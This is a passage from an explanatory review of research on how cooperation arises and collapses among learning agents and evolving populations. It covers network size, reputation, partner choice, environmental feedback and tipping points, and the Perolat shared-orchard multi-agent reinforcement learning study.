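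The population then began an endless cycle among Generous Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate and Anti-Tit-for-Tat, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold explains part of this cycle. Generous Tit-for-Tat has an r of 0.75, well above c/b = 0.2, so cooperating more with it raises a player's payoff, which favours Always Cooperate. But Always Cooperate has an r of zero, so players gain by exploiting it, and Anti-Tit-for-Tat defects against it nearly every time.

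Cooperation nevertheless stayed close to 100% throughout this cycle of leading strategies. Two Anti-Tit-for-Tat players cooperate with each other only half the time, so even when this strategy was the most common, presumably only a small share of the population used it, with the rest spread across many other strategies. Earlier models in which players imitate successful ones also produced cycles, but those included phases of widespread defection.

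### How many neighbours?

Most learners interact with only part of the population. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. In every round, a learner chose a single action to use with all its neighbours, knowing only how many had cooperated in the previous round. The dilemma was mild, with a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 0.1.

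After two million rounds, cooperation was highest when players had three neighbours. Ku and colleagues also tried scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most players have few. In these networks, cooperation was highest among players with four neighbours.

A learner with k neighbours needs separate estimates for k + 1 situations, one for each possible number of cooperating neighbours (0 to k). With 12 neighbours, many of these situations are so rare that the learner never forms good estimates for them. Learners in these large neighbourhoods typically cooperated for one round at a time and changed their action in 14% of rounds. With three neighbours, they typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and defected for about 15. A higher learning rate, which makes more use of each rare experience, raised cooperation in large neighbourhoods and lowered it in small ones,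 as one would expect from this explanation.

With only one neighbour, learners almost always defected, which Ku and colleagues attribute to too little information. For example, a learner doesn't see its own last move, so it cannot learn Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The grid may also contribute, because each learner draws its neighbours at random from those nearby, and the one it watches may not be watching it. The scale-free networks are better evidence that a little more information helps, because their links run both ways and cooperation still rose as the number of neighbours increased from two to four.

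Even with three neighbours, cooperation was only modest. Averaged over all learners, the estimated value of defecting was higher than that of cooperating in every situation. With a discount factor of 0.7 or less, cooperation almost disappeared at every neighbourhood size. The hubs of the scale-free networks hardly cooperated at all, whereas in models of imitation they usually sustain cooperation.

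Cooperation also depends on the shape of the network. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that used small neural networks to estimate the value of each action. Each agent played a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last action. In random networks where any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours will probably face a different opponent next time, so it benefits less from having cooperated with one that reciprocates. Son and colleagues compare this to a lower discount factor.

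Son and colleagues also kept the number of links fixed and moved some of them at random, which created shortcuts across the network. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when agents were on average more than 3.5 links apart, but rose above 90% in some networks where the average was less than 3. They think defection spreads faster along shorter paths. But moving links also breaks up groups of agents that are all connected to each other, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

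Links that keep changing can harm cooperation even more. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011) reports that, in an evolutionary model on scale-free networks, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanished when links changed at random as often as players revised their strategies.

### Reputation

Players who never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if others learn how they behaved. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* models this with 100 Q-learners that each have a good or bad reputation. A player's reputation becomes good when it cooperates and bad when it defects. Each player sees its partner's reputation with probability q (which no longer stands for forgiveness) and otherwise assumes the reputation is good.

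Suppose everyone cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. A player that defects against a good partner saves c now. In the next round, its new partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. Discounted by one round, the expected loss is γqb, so cooperation is stable if

γq > c/b

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, γ has to be above about 0.22. The simulated learners had a γ of 0.999 and did move from general defection to cooperating with good partners. The simulation made them defect against bad partners from the start, which left them less to learn.

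The flaw in this reputation rule is that a player who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation, just like one who exploits a cooperator. The paper also examines eight more elaborate rules, the "leading eight", under which a good player can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. If players can almost always see reputations, all eight can sustain cooperation when γ > c/b, the same condition as for Grim Trigger between two players.

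### Choosing partners

A player who knows how others have acted may also be able to avoid defectors. Son and colleagues let agents in a fully connected group of 32 choose whom to play, based on each candidate's recent actions. Mutual cooperation became common whether agents saw the last 1, 5 or 10 actions, but it took about twice as long to peak with the longer records. The longer records also helped defectors choose victims, because they could pick agents that always cooperate and avoid those that retaliate, whose records include some defections.

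When agents saw only one past action, telling them exactly whom they were facing reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions, compared with more than 50% when they saw 5 or 10 actions. Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it only needs to learn to exploit the partner it has picked, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many different exploiters.

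Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied partner choice with just two agents. Each learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for keeping or cutting the link between them. They played only if both chose to link, and otherwise each got a reward of 0. Ostracism here means linking to a partner that has cooperated and cutting off one that has defected.

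Two agents that learned everything from scratch ended up defecting, even when they could change the link in every round. Ueshima and colleagues then forced one agent to always cooperate while it learned when to keep the link. When neither agent could cut the link, the other agent learned to exploit the cooperator. When they could cut it in every round, cooperation declined after about 100,000 episodes of ten rounds each but then recovered. By the end, the cooperator chose to link with its partner 63% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 40% of the time after the partner had defected.

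In another experiment, one agent had to practise ostracism but could learn whether to cooperate. Both agents defected, partly because mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 0, the same as having no link, so a defector loses nothing when another defector cuts it off. Ostracism reinforced existing cooperation but did not create it. When one agent had to play Tit-for-Tat, ostracism was barely necessary. Most runs reached mutual cooperation even with a permanent link, because that agent could already respond to defection by defecting.

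The freedom to form links can also destroy cooperation. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) models a population of 100 that changes through birth and death instead of learning. A newborn links to its parent, to each of its parent's contacts with one probability, and to each stranger with another. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to provide a benefit that their contacts share, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce.

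Cooperation spreads when links to strangers are rare, because cooperators then mostly interact with cooperative relatives. But once most of the population cooperates, almost any additional link brings a benefit, so individuals that link to more strangers have more offspring. Cooperators then meet more defectors, and cooperation collapses. Unlike Ueshima and colleagues' cooperator, these individuals cannot choose links according to how others behave.

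Penalizing each link can rescue cooperation by keeping the number of links down. But a larger benefit from cooperation makes links to strangers more attractive, so preventing the collapse takes a larger penalty. In some of Akçay's simulations, the penalties were so large that the population had a lower average fitness than a less cooperative one without them. Cooperation also survived when links carried a penalty and newborns had a fixed, high chance of inheriting their parents' contacts.

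A collapse of this kind may come with some warning. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a single cheater into a related model under gradually changing conditions. The higher the risk of collapse, the longer the population took on average to eliminate cheaters.

### Learning where to go

Agents can also change their neighbours by moving. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) put 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a public good that everyone nearby consumed and that slowly spread to neighbouring patches. Crowding reduced everyone's payoff. The agents could not change type, and used Q-learning only to decide whether to stay or move one patch left or right.

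The cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and formed clusters there, which made the group worse off. When both types learned at the same rate, total welfare was 1,977, against 2,199 when everyone moved at random. Cooperators produce the same amount wherever they are, so the total benefit barely changed, while losses from crowding rose from 352 to 576. Movement was in effect a second social dilemma, in which each agent gains by moving to a rich patch but makes it more crowded for the others.

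Differences in learning speed had saved cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, but here they reduced welfare. The losses were largest when cooperators learned quickly and defectors slowly. In some of these cases, the clusters turned into bands that travelled around the ring, because most agents had come to prefer the same direction. The bands could appear or disappear with further training, but welfare stayed lower than it was under random movement.

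Zhang and Zhao then penalized agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others. With equal learning rates, this penalty almost eliminated the clusters and raised welfare to 2,203. When only the cooperators learned, the penalty recovered about 63% of the lost welfare.

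## A public good whose environment can collapse

The payoffs in the donation and public goods games stay the same however the players behave, but in many shared environments, behaviour can change the payoffs. If farmers let too much phosphorus run into a lake, for example, it can lose most of its fish, and everyone who uses it then has less to gain from then on. Games that include this effect can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate even if nobody will ever recognise, reward or retaliate against what they do. This could matter most in large groups. Barfuss and colleagues noted in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many, mostly anonymous participants, and that nobody has the power to enforce cooperation on a problem like climate change.

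### Two states of the world

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, built a model with climate change in mind. Its actors are cities, states or unions of states, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), and they cooperate by cutting emissions, for example. While the environment is prosperous, they play an ordinary public goods game. Each defector adds to the risk that the environment collapses into a degraded state. With N actors, the chance of collapse in each round is

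q × (number of defectors)/N

In the degraded state, every actor gets the same low payoff m, whatever it does. Each round, the environment recovers with a small fixed probability that the actors cannot influence. The actors have no memory of each other's moves and cannot make agreements, so an actor's policy depends only on the state of the environment.

Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, a chapter of a university course, works through the version with two actors. A round is a year, contributing costs 5, and the multiplication factor is 1.2. In the prosperous state, the payoffs to you are:

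| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns 2 points more than cooperating. If both actors defect, the environment has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, because Barfuss assumes the world has about 50 years left to avert a collapse under current policies. If only one defects, the chance is 1%. Recovery takes 10,000 years on average.

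An actor therefore has to weigh 2 extra points now against an extra 1% risk of collapse. Suppose m is −6 and the other actor cooperates. A collapse then lowers the actor's payoff by 7 points a year, from 1 to −6. With γ at 0.965, this year and all later years together count about 29 times as much as this year alone, so the total loss is about 200 points. A 1% chance of losing 200 points is an expected loss of 2 points, which cancels the gain from defecting. With a higher γ, the actor does better by cooperating.

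If the other actor defects, a collapse will probably come anyway, and cooperating can only delay it. Even with γ at 0.99, the prosperous years that two defectors can expect together count only about 34 times as much as this year. Without them, each actor loses 6 × 34, again about 200 points, so cooperation is the best reply to defection only if γ is above roughly 0.99.

For m = −6, there are thus three kinds of game:

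| Discount factor | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.965 | Defect | Defect | Tragedy |
| 0.965 to 0.99 | Cooperate | Defect | Coordination |
| Above 0.99 | Cooperate | Cooperate | "Comedy" |

An actor with a γ of 0.965 gives a payoff 20 years away half the weight of an immediate one. With a γ of 0.99, a payoff has to be 69 years away before its weight falls to half.

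A more severe collapse has a similar effect to greater patience. If γ is 0.98, the game is a tragedy when m is above about −3, a comedy when m is below about −8, and a coordination game in between.

The same incentives apply to learners. The 2020 analysis used actor–critic learning, in which an agent keeps an explicit policy and separately estimates how good each situation is. pyCRLD's *Ecological Public Good*, a page of code from Barfuss's research group, uses the same prisoner's dilemma with a γ of 0.9, but the environment collapses and recovers much faster. The risk of collapse turns the dilemma into a coordination game, where two learners can end up both cooperating or both defecting, depending on their initial policies.

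### Why larger groups need a worse threat

One actor's defection adds only q/N to the risk of collapse, so its effect shrinks as the group grows. The amount the actor saves by defecting doesn't shrink, and in a large group it is close to the full cost c.

The loss that each actor would suffer in a collapse therefore has to grow with the number of actors. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* reports that, for large groups, the critical impact of a collapse settles at a fixed value per actor, which does not depend on the multiplication factor r. If the degraded state is practically permanent, the model's rules imply that cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation when

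−m/N > c(1 − γ)/q

approximately. With c = 5, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2.5. Two actors with this discount factor need an m below about −1, but a hundred actors need one below about −250. This is an enormous loss in a game where full cooperation earns each of them 1 point a year.

The 2020 paper also found that even very patient actors can face a tragedy. This can happen when the environment recovers quickly after a collapse. If recovery took ten years on average instead of 10,000, Barfuss's formulas imply that even an actor who valued all future years equally would exploit a cooperator unless m was below −17.

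### When cooperation repairs the damage

Actors may also be able to restore the environment themselves. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses a two-player donation game where the benefit is b_A in a productive state and b_B in a degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both players cooperate, and in the degraded state if either defects.

Suppose both players cooperate in both states. A player that defects once saves c, but in the next round it receives b_B instead of b_A. Both players cooperate in that round, so the environment then recovers. Cooperation in both states is stable if the discounted loss is greater than the saving:

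γ(b_A − b_B) > c, which means γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, γ has to be above 1/3. In simulations with these payoffs and γ = 0.999, Q-learners that started by defecting in both states consistently learned to cooperate in both.

This policy amounts to cooperating unconditionally, which is never stable in the ordinary repeated donation game. It works here because the degraded environment lowers a defector's payoff even if its partner never retaliates. The players could also cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one, which requires only γ > c/b_A. But that policy is as fragile as Grim Trigger when players defect by accident.

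The paper's group version is a public goods game with k members and multiplication factors r_A and r_B. In the productive state, the chance of degradation equals the share of members who defect. In the degraded state, the environment recovers only if everyone cooperates. A lone defector in the productive state saves c − r_A c/k, and has a 1/k chance of causing one round at the lower factor. Cooperation is the better choice if

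c − r_A c/k < γ(r_A − r_B)c/k

which simplifies to

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

This is the full condition for stable cooperation as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. An agent that holds out in the degraded state always delays recovery by one round and loses γ(r_A − r_B)c as a result. If this loss is at least c, holding out cannot benefit the agent.

When r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, γ(r_A − r_B) is 1.35 and the upper limit on group size is 4.35. A lone defector in a group of four saves 0.25c and can expect to lose about 0.34c, so cooperation is stable. In a group of five, it saves 0.4c and can expect to lose 0.27c, so cooperation is not stable.

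More patience would not help the group of five. Even a γ of 1 would raise the limit only to 4.5, because the damage from one defection lasts a single round if everyone then cooperates. In the 2020 model, a collapse can last for thousands of years, so a patient actor has far more to lose. In the paper's simulations of 105 learners, which used slightly different factors, groups of three learned to cooperate, but cooperation became less common in larger groups.

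### How fast the environment should respond

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies how the timing of such feedback affects cooperation. In a stochastic game, the players' actions help determine which game they play next. Here, the players form an evolving population and copy successful strategies under the Fermi rule. A strategy can depend on the current game and everyone's moves in the previous round.

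In the simplest case, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2 in the better game and 1.2 in the worse one. Players reached the better game only after both had cooperated. They rarely cooperated when they played only one of the games, but when their behaviour moved them between the two, the population quickly approached full cooperation.

A defector lost twice, because its partner might retaliate and the game itself got worse. For example, suppose one of two players using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift defects once. It gets b₁ in that round and nothing in the next, when both defect. They then return to cooperation, but the first round of it still takes place in the worse game and pays b₂ − c. Three rounds of uninterrupted cooperation would have paid 3(b₁ − c), so defecting does not pay if

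2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c

With these payoffs, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the right-hand side is 2. In a single repeated game the condition is b ≥ 2c, which fails in the worse game and only just holds in the better one.

Hilbe and colleagues then compared four kinds of feedback in a four-player public goods game. The multiplication factor was 1.6 after full cooperation and could fall as low as 1.

| Effect of defection on the multiplication factor | Cooperation rate |
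|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 90% |
| Gradual decline | 77% |
| Delayed decline | 68% |
| None, the factor stays high | 15% |

Cooperation was therefore lowest when the public good kept its full value whatever the players did. In another two-player version, mutual cooperation in the worse game led back to the better one only with some probability. Payoffs were highest when this probability was intermediate, because players had less to fear from defecting if recovery was too likely, and an accidental defection did lasting damage if it was too unlikely.

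### Why cooperation may rise and fall

An environment that responds to behaviour can also produce endless fluctuation. The best-known model of this is in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016). It describes evolution in a population whose members neither learn from experience nor take the future into account. The share of cooperators, x, grows when cooperators currently earn more than defectors and shrinks when they earn less.

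The environment has a quality n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (replete), which changes at the rate

n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here θ is the rate at which cooperators improve the environment relative to the rate at which defectors degrade it. If θ is 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

Weitz and colleagues assume that defection earns more in a resource-rich environment and cooperation earns more in a depleted one. A population of defectors in a depleted environment therefore switches to cooperation, and the environment recovers. Defection then earns more again, so defectors take over, the environment declines, and the cycle repeats.

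The strength of the incentives determines whether the cycle lasts. In one of the paper's examples, an individual who switches to cooperation in the depleted environment gains 0.25 if the others defect and 1.5 if they cooperate, a ratio of 1 to 6. An individual who switches to defection in the replete environment gains 0.25 if the others defect and 0.5 if they cooperate, a ratio of 1 to 2. Whenever the second ratio is larger than the first, the swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. If the first individuals to cooperate in the depleted environment gained more than 0.75, the cycle would die out and the population would settle at a steady mix. A policy to stop the cycle should therefore reward people who cooperate in a depleted environment before others do.

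In the 2020 model, by contrast, defection always earns more in the short run, and only concern for the future can make cooperation worthwhile. Hilbe and colleagues point out that cooperators die out in models like Weitz's if defection earns more in every state of the environment. A learner with a γ of zero, which also responds only to current payoffs, might go through similar cycles, but the 2016 paper does not test any learners.

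*Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) extended this kind of model to environments that grow, decay or tip by themselves. They found that the outcome also depends on how fast the environment changes relative to how fast people change their strategies.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

In the numerical example from Weitz and colleagues, cooperation takes over when n is below 0.5 and defection takes over when n is above 0.75. Between these values, either can persist. At n = 0.6, for instance, cooperation spreads if more than about 14% of the population already cooperates, and otherwise dies out.

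Suppose almost everyone cooperates at n = 0.6 and the environment then improves to n = 0.8, so defection takes over. Returning n to 0.6 will not restore cooperation, because n has to fall below 0.5 before cooperation can spread from a few individuals. This is hysteresis, where the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

Many natural systems have hysteresis of their own. *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points* (Wagener and de Zeeuw, 2021) models users who pollute a shared lake. Long-run pollution rises with their total emissions until both reach 1. Any further increase in emissions tips the lake, and pollution jumps by an amount b. To tip it back, the users have to cut their total emissions below 1 − b. If b is 0.9, they have to cut them below 0.1, even though the lake was healthy at 1 before it tipped. If b is greater than 1,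 even stopping all emissions won't restore the lake.

The danger of tipping can make restraint rational for each user, as it did in the 2020 model. Each user benefits from its own emissions and suffers from the pollution. With ten users and b = 0.9, staying just at the tipping point is best for the group when the weight they put on pollution damage is between about 0.09 and 0.5. But if this weight is below 0.38, one user can gain by emitting more and tipping the lake, so the users need some kind of agreement.

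Wagener and de Zeeuw therefore let some users form a coalition that acts in its members' joint interest while the others act alone. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Stable coalitions could often prevent the lake from tipping, and where they could not, the loss from tipping was small. Tipping the lake back was generally harder for them, because it could require so much cooperation that members did better to leave and let others make the cuts. Wagener and de Zeeuw conclude that a system that could physically be restored may stay tipped because its users cannot sustain enough cooperation.

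The users in this model calculate their best choices in advance. *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) includes reinforcement learners, and finds that tipping elements can create some incentives that help conservation and others that harm it. Its theory also predicts social tipping points, beyond which cooperation sustains itself.

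### Unknown risks, unequal actors and impossible recovery

The 2020 model's thresholds apply to actors that estimate the risk accurately. Reinforcement learners that relied only on their own experience would have to go through collapses to estimate it that well. With Barfuss's parameters, each collapse would last 10,000 rounds on average. Two constant defectors would spend only about 0.5% of their time in the prosperous state, so they would have few chances to learn the value of cooperating in that state.

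People may not know the risks either. According to *On the sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, earlier research found that groups still act to avoid a catastrophic threshold when they are unsure how bad crossing it would be, but that collective action breaks down when they are unsure where it lies. The paper sets out to test a theory that predicts groups can cope with a little uncertainty about where the threshold is. The 2020 model leaves this problem out, because it has no hidden threshold and every defection adds the same known amount of risk.

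Diekert (2015) is more optimistic about hidden thresholds. In his model, the threat of disaster can help users coordinate on caution. They may still deplete the resource immediately because they expect others to do so, even though preserving it would be better for all. Users do best to search for the threshold only once, and caution remains the better choice for each user up to a high probability that the others will be aggressive.

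Differences between actors can undermine cooperation even when the environment follows simple rules. Suppose two actors in Barfuss's example both have a γ of 0.98, but one expects to get −9 a year after a collapse and the other expects −2. By their own estimates, the first does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and the second does best to defect. So the first gets −2 a year and the second gets 3, while the environment has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The 2020 paper suggests that polarised beliefs about climate change could threaten global agreements in this way.

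The models also make different assumptions about recovery. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a single round of full cooperation restores the environment, whereas in the 2020 model it recovers by chance. Some resources may not recover at all. In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, inspection and punishment can bring a whole population to cooperate, but the resource still runs out if it regrows more slowly than even cooperators harvest it. A fishery with falling capacity poses a similar problem.

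## Harvesting apples: depletion and recovery in a shared orchard

In most of the models so far, cooperating is a single move. A harvester instead has to find the resource, reach it and repeatedly decide whether to take some, wait or move on, so any restraint shows only in its overall pattern of behaviour. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore treated cooperation as a property of policies, not of single actions. They called such games sequential social dilemmas and studied two, Gathering and Wolfpack. Some of the same researchers then built a larger game, in which twelve agents share an orchard that they can permanently strip of apples.

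### Gathering and Wolfpack

To find out whether a long game is a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions and sorted the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones. They then let these policies play each other and recorded the average payoffs: R each if both cooperate, P each if both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

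R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or taking turns to exploit each other. The last gives players a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple reappears a fixed time after someone picks it. An agent can also fire a beam, and a rival that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent firing as defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples reappeared more slowly or when removed rivals stayed out longer.

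In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and both get a larger reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. Cooperating means hunting as a pair. Both games turned out to contain prisoner's dilemmas, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard the behaviors are to learn, which a payoff table leaves out. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

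Unexpectedly, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more in both games, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a high discount factor makes cooperation stable. In Gathering, this is probably because chasing a rival takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

### An orchard that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change the shooter's or the target's score, but the target can't collect apples while it is away, and the shooter has spent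 time aiming. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the orchard returns to its initial state.

The agents learn independently with deep Q-networks. These use a neural network instead of a Q-table because the orchard has too many possible views for an agent to fill in a row for each. The agents' discount factor is 0.99, and their exploration rate falls gradually from 1 to 0.1.

An empty square grows a new apple with a probability that depends on the number of apples within two squares of it. The average wait is 1 divided by that probability, as long as the neighbouring apples stay where they are:

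| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

In an isolated, cross-shaped patch of five squares, every square is within two squares of all the others. An agent that picks all five apples gets 5 points, and the patch stays bare for the rest of the episode. An agent that always leaves three apples can pick a new one about every 10 steps, or nearly 100 in an episode, because each of the two empty squares has a 5% chance of regrowth per step. If it leaves only two, it gets a new apple about every 34 steps, or roughly 30 in an episode.

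A lone agent should leave the last three apples unpicked. With γ at 0.99, an apple every 10 steps has a discounted value of about 10 points, compared with 3 for picking those three now. But if n agents share the patch equally, each one's share of the future harvest is worth only about 10/n. With four or more agents this is less than 3, so each does better to strip the patch even if all the others would have held back. If the others would strip it anyway, an agent gains nothing by leaving apples.

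Perolat and colleagues trained a lone agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes picked every apple. The trained agent learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the stock.

### Four ways to measure a group

In a group, the score of a single agent can be misleading, since one agent may prosper while the orchard dies. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures:

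| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected by the whole group, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents in the game, not counting those in time-out |

If Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects and N is the number of agents, equality is

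1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Equality is 1 if all twelve agents collect the same number of apples and 1/12 if one agent collects them all. Sustainability is about 500 if the group picks apples at a steady rate throughout the 1,000 steps, and about 250 if it picks at a steady rate but runs out halfway. Peace is 12 if nobody ever hits anyone.

### Plenty, depletion and recovery

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

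For about the first 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. At first the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they came across, and the group's efficiency was already close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for areas with more apples. They also learned to stop firing, because removing a rival brought no benefit when apples were plentiful. Peace therefore rose while sustainability slowly fell.

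Around episode 900, the agents became good enough at harvesting to destroy the stock. By roughly the middle of an episode, no apples were left and none could grow. At the lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random, and every agent was worse off.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500, after agents discovered that hitting a rival when apples are scarce prevents it from taking the next one. They then learned to fire when apples were less scarce too, and fighting became steadily more common. As peace fell, efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, and the stock lasted for the whole episode.

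The orchard recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so one hit every five steps keeps five of the twelve agents out of the game on average. The remaining agents are less likely to exhaust a patch, even if they pick as fast as they can.

Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by training agents without the beam. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended. Going through hundreds of ruined episodes was not enough to teach them restraint. An agent that left apples unpicked would mostly have been leaving them for others.

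### Territory and inequality

The beam can also turn part of a commons into something close to private property. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive others away and keep a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven roamed over the rest of the map, stripped most of it and each collected fewer apples. An agent that holds a territory has the same incentives as the lone agent on the small map, because it gets all the apples that grow back in its territory.

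When every agent could fire, the harvest was more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out. Perolat and colleagues compared a map with four walled regions, each with a single entrance, to one with two additional entrances per region and one with no inner walls. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to guard a region took a large share of the apples for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. On a fourth map, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples, the early leader's advantage lasted.

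On the maps where agents struggled to keep others out, those that learned first gained no such advantage. Territory thus protected the apple stock inside it but increased inequality. Hardin's proposal to divide a commons into private property raises the same question of who gets the best land.

### Why everyone ends up firing

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to work out the incentives behind the fighting. The diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the average payoff of two options against the number of participants who choose each. Here the options were whole policies the agents had already learned, one that uses the beam and one that does not. They mixed the two types of agent in different proportions and measured how many apples each type collected.

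After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that fired collected more than agents that didn't, regardless of how many agents fired. The only Nash equilibrium in this simplified game is therefore for every agent to fire. But the group's average was highest when seven agents did not fire. Firing is the selfish choice in this social dilemma, but the dilemma is unusual because the group would not do best if every agent stopped firing, as too many would then harvest at once.

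The effect of one agent's choice on the others also changed during training. After 500 episodes, if one agent switched from firing to not firing, all the others collected fewer apples. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were not firing, the same switch helped the agents that still fired and hurt those that didn't. Presumably, an agent that doesn't fire is no threat to those that do, but it competes with the other non-firing agents for unguarded apples.

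The diagram depends on which policies it compares. A third policy, such as firing only at agents that strip a patch, might change the equilibrium. These agents showed no sign of having learned to punish this way; they fired to get apples for themselves.

### A recovery without cooperation

If cooperating means giving up some of one's own reward to benefit the group, the orchard recovered without cooperation. Firing the beam earns an agent more than not firing, whatever mix of the two the other agents choose, so the agents that reduce pressure on the apple stock by firing sacrifice nothing. There is also no evidence that the agents still in the game had learned to hold back in the open orchard. The beam protects the stock by reducing the number of harvesters, much as war, poaching and disease protected Hardin's pasture by keeping down the numbers of people and animals.

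The holder of a territory shows restraint by leaving apples to regrow. But like the lone agent, it does this for its own later benefit and without any loss to itself.

Perolat and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. Their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, yet the stock survives, so trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. That is a fair reading if the aim is to keep the stock alive and the harvest large, since both returned to their early levels. But this recovery is weak evidence that such agents would limit themselves if they could no longer remove each other, and the run without the beam suggests that they would not. An observer who tracked only the number of apples could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agents in the third phase had agreed to stop removing each other.

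### People in a similar commons

The orchard resembles a computer game that researchers had already used with human players. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five people move figures around a shared grid and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more remained. A group that collected everything at once would get little more than the 210 tokens on the grid at the start. It could expect up to 665 in a four-minute period if it kept the grid about half full and collected the remaining tokens just before time ran out.

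Groups that could neither talk nor punish each other emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods. A little experience therefore made people worse at conserving the resource, just as it did with the learning agents in their second phase.

When players could exchange text messages before a period, their group harvested about 92 more tokens than the baseline of about 298. They discussed where and when to harvest, and often agreed to all wait for a set time so the tokens could grow back. Groups that exchanged messages in the first three periods harvested almost as well in the next three, when they could no longer communicate.

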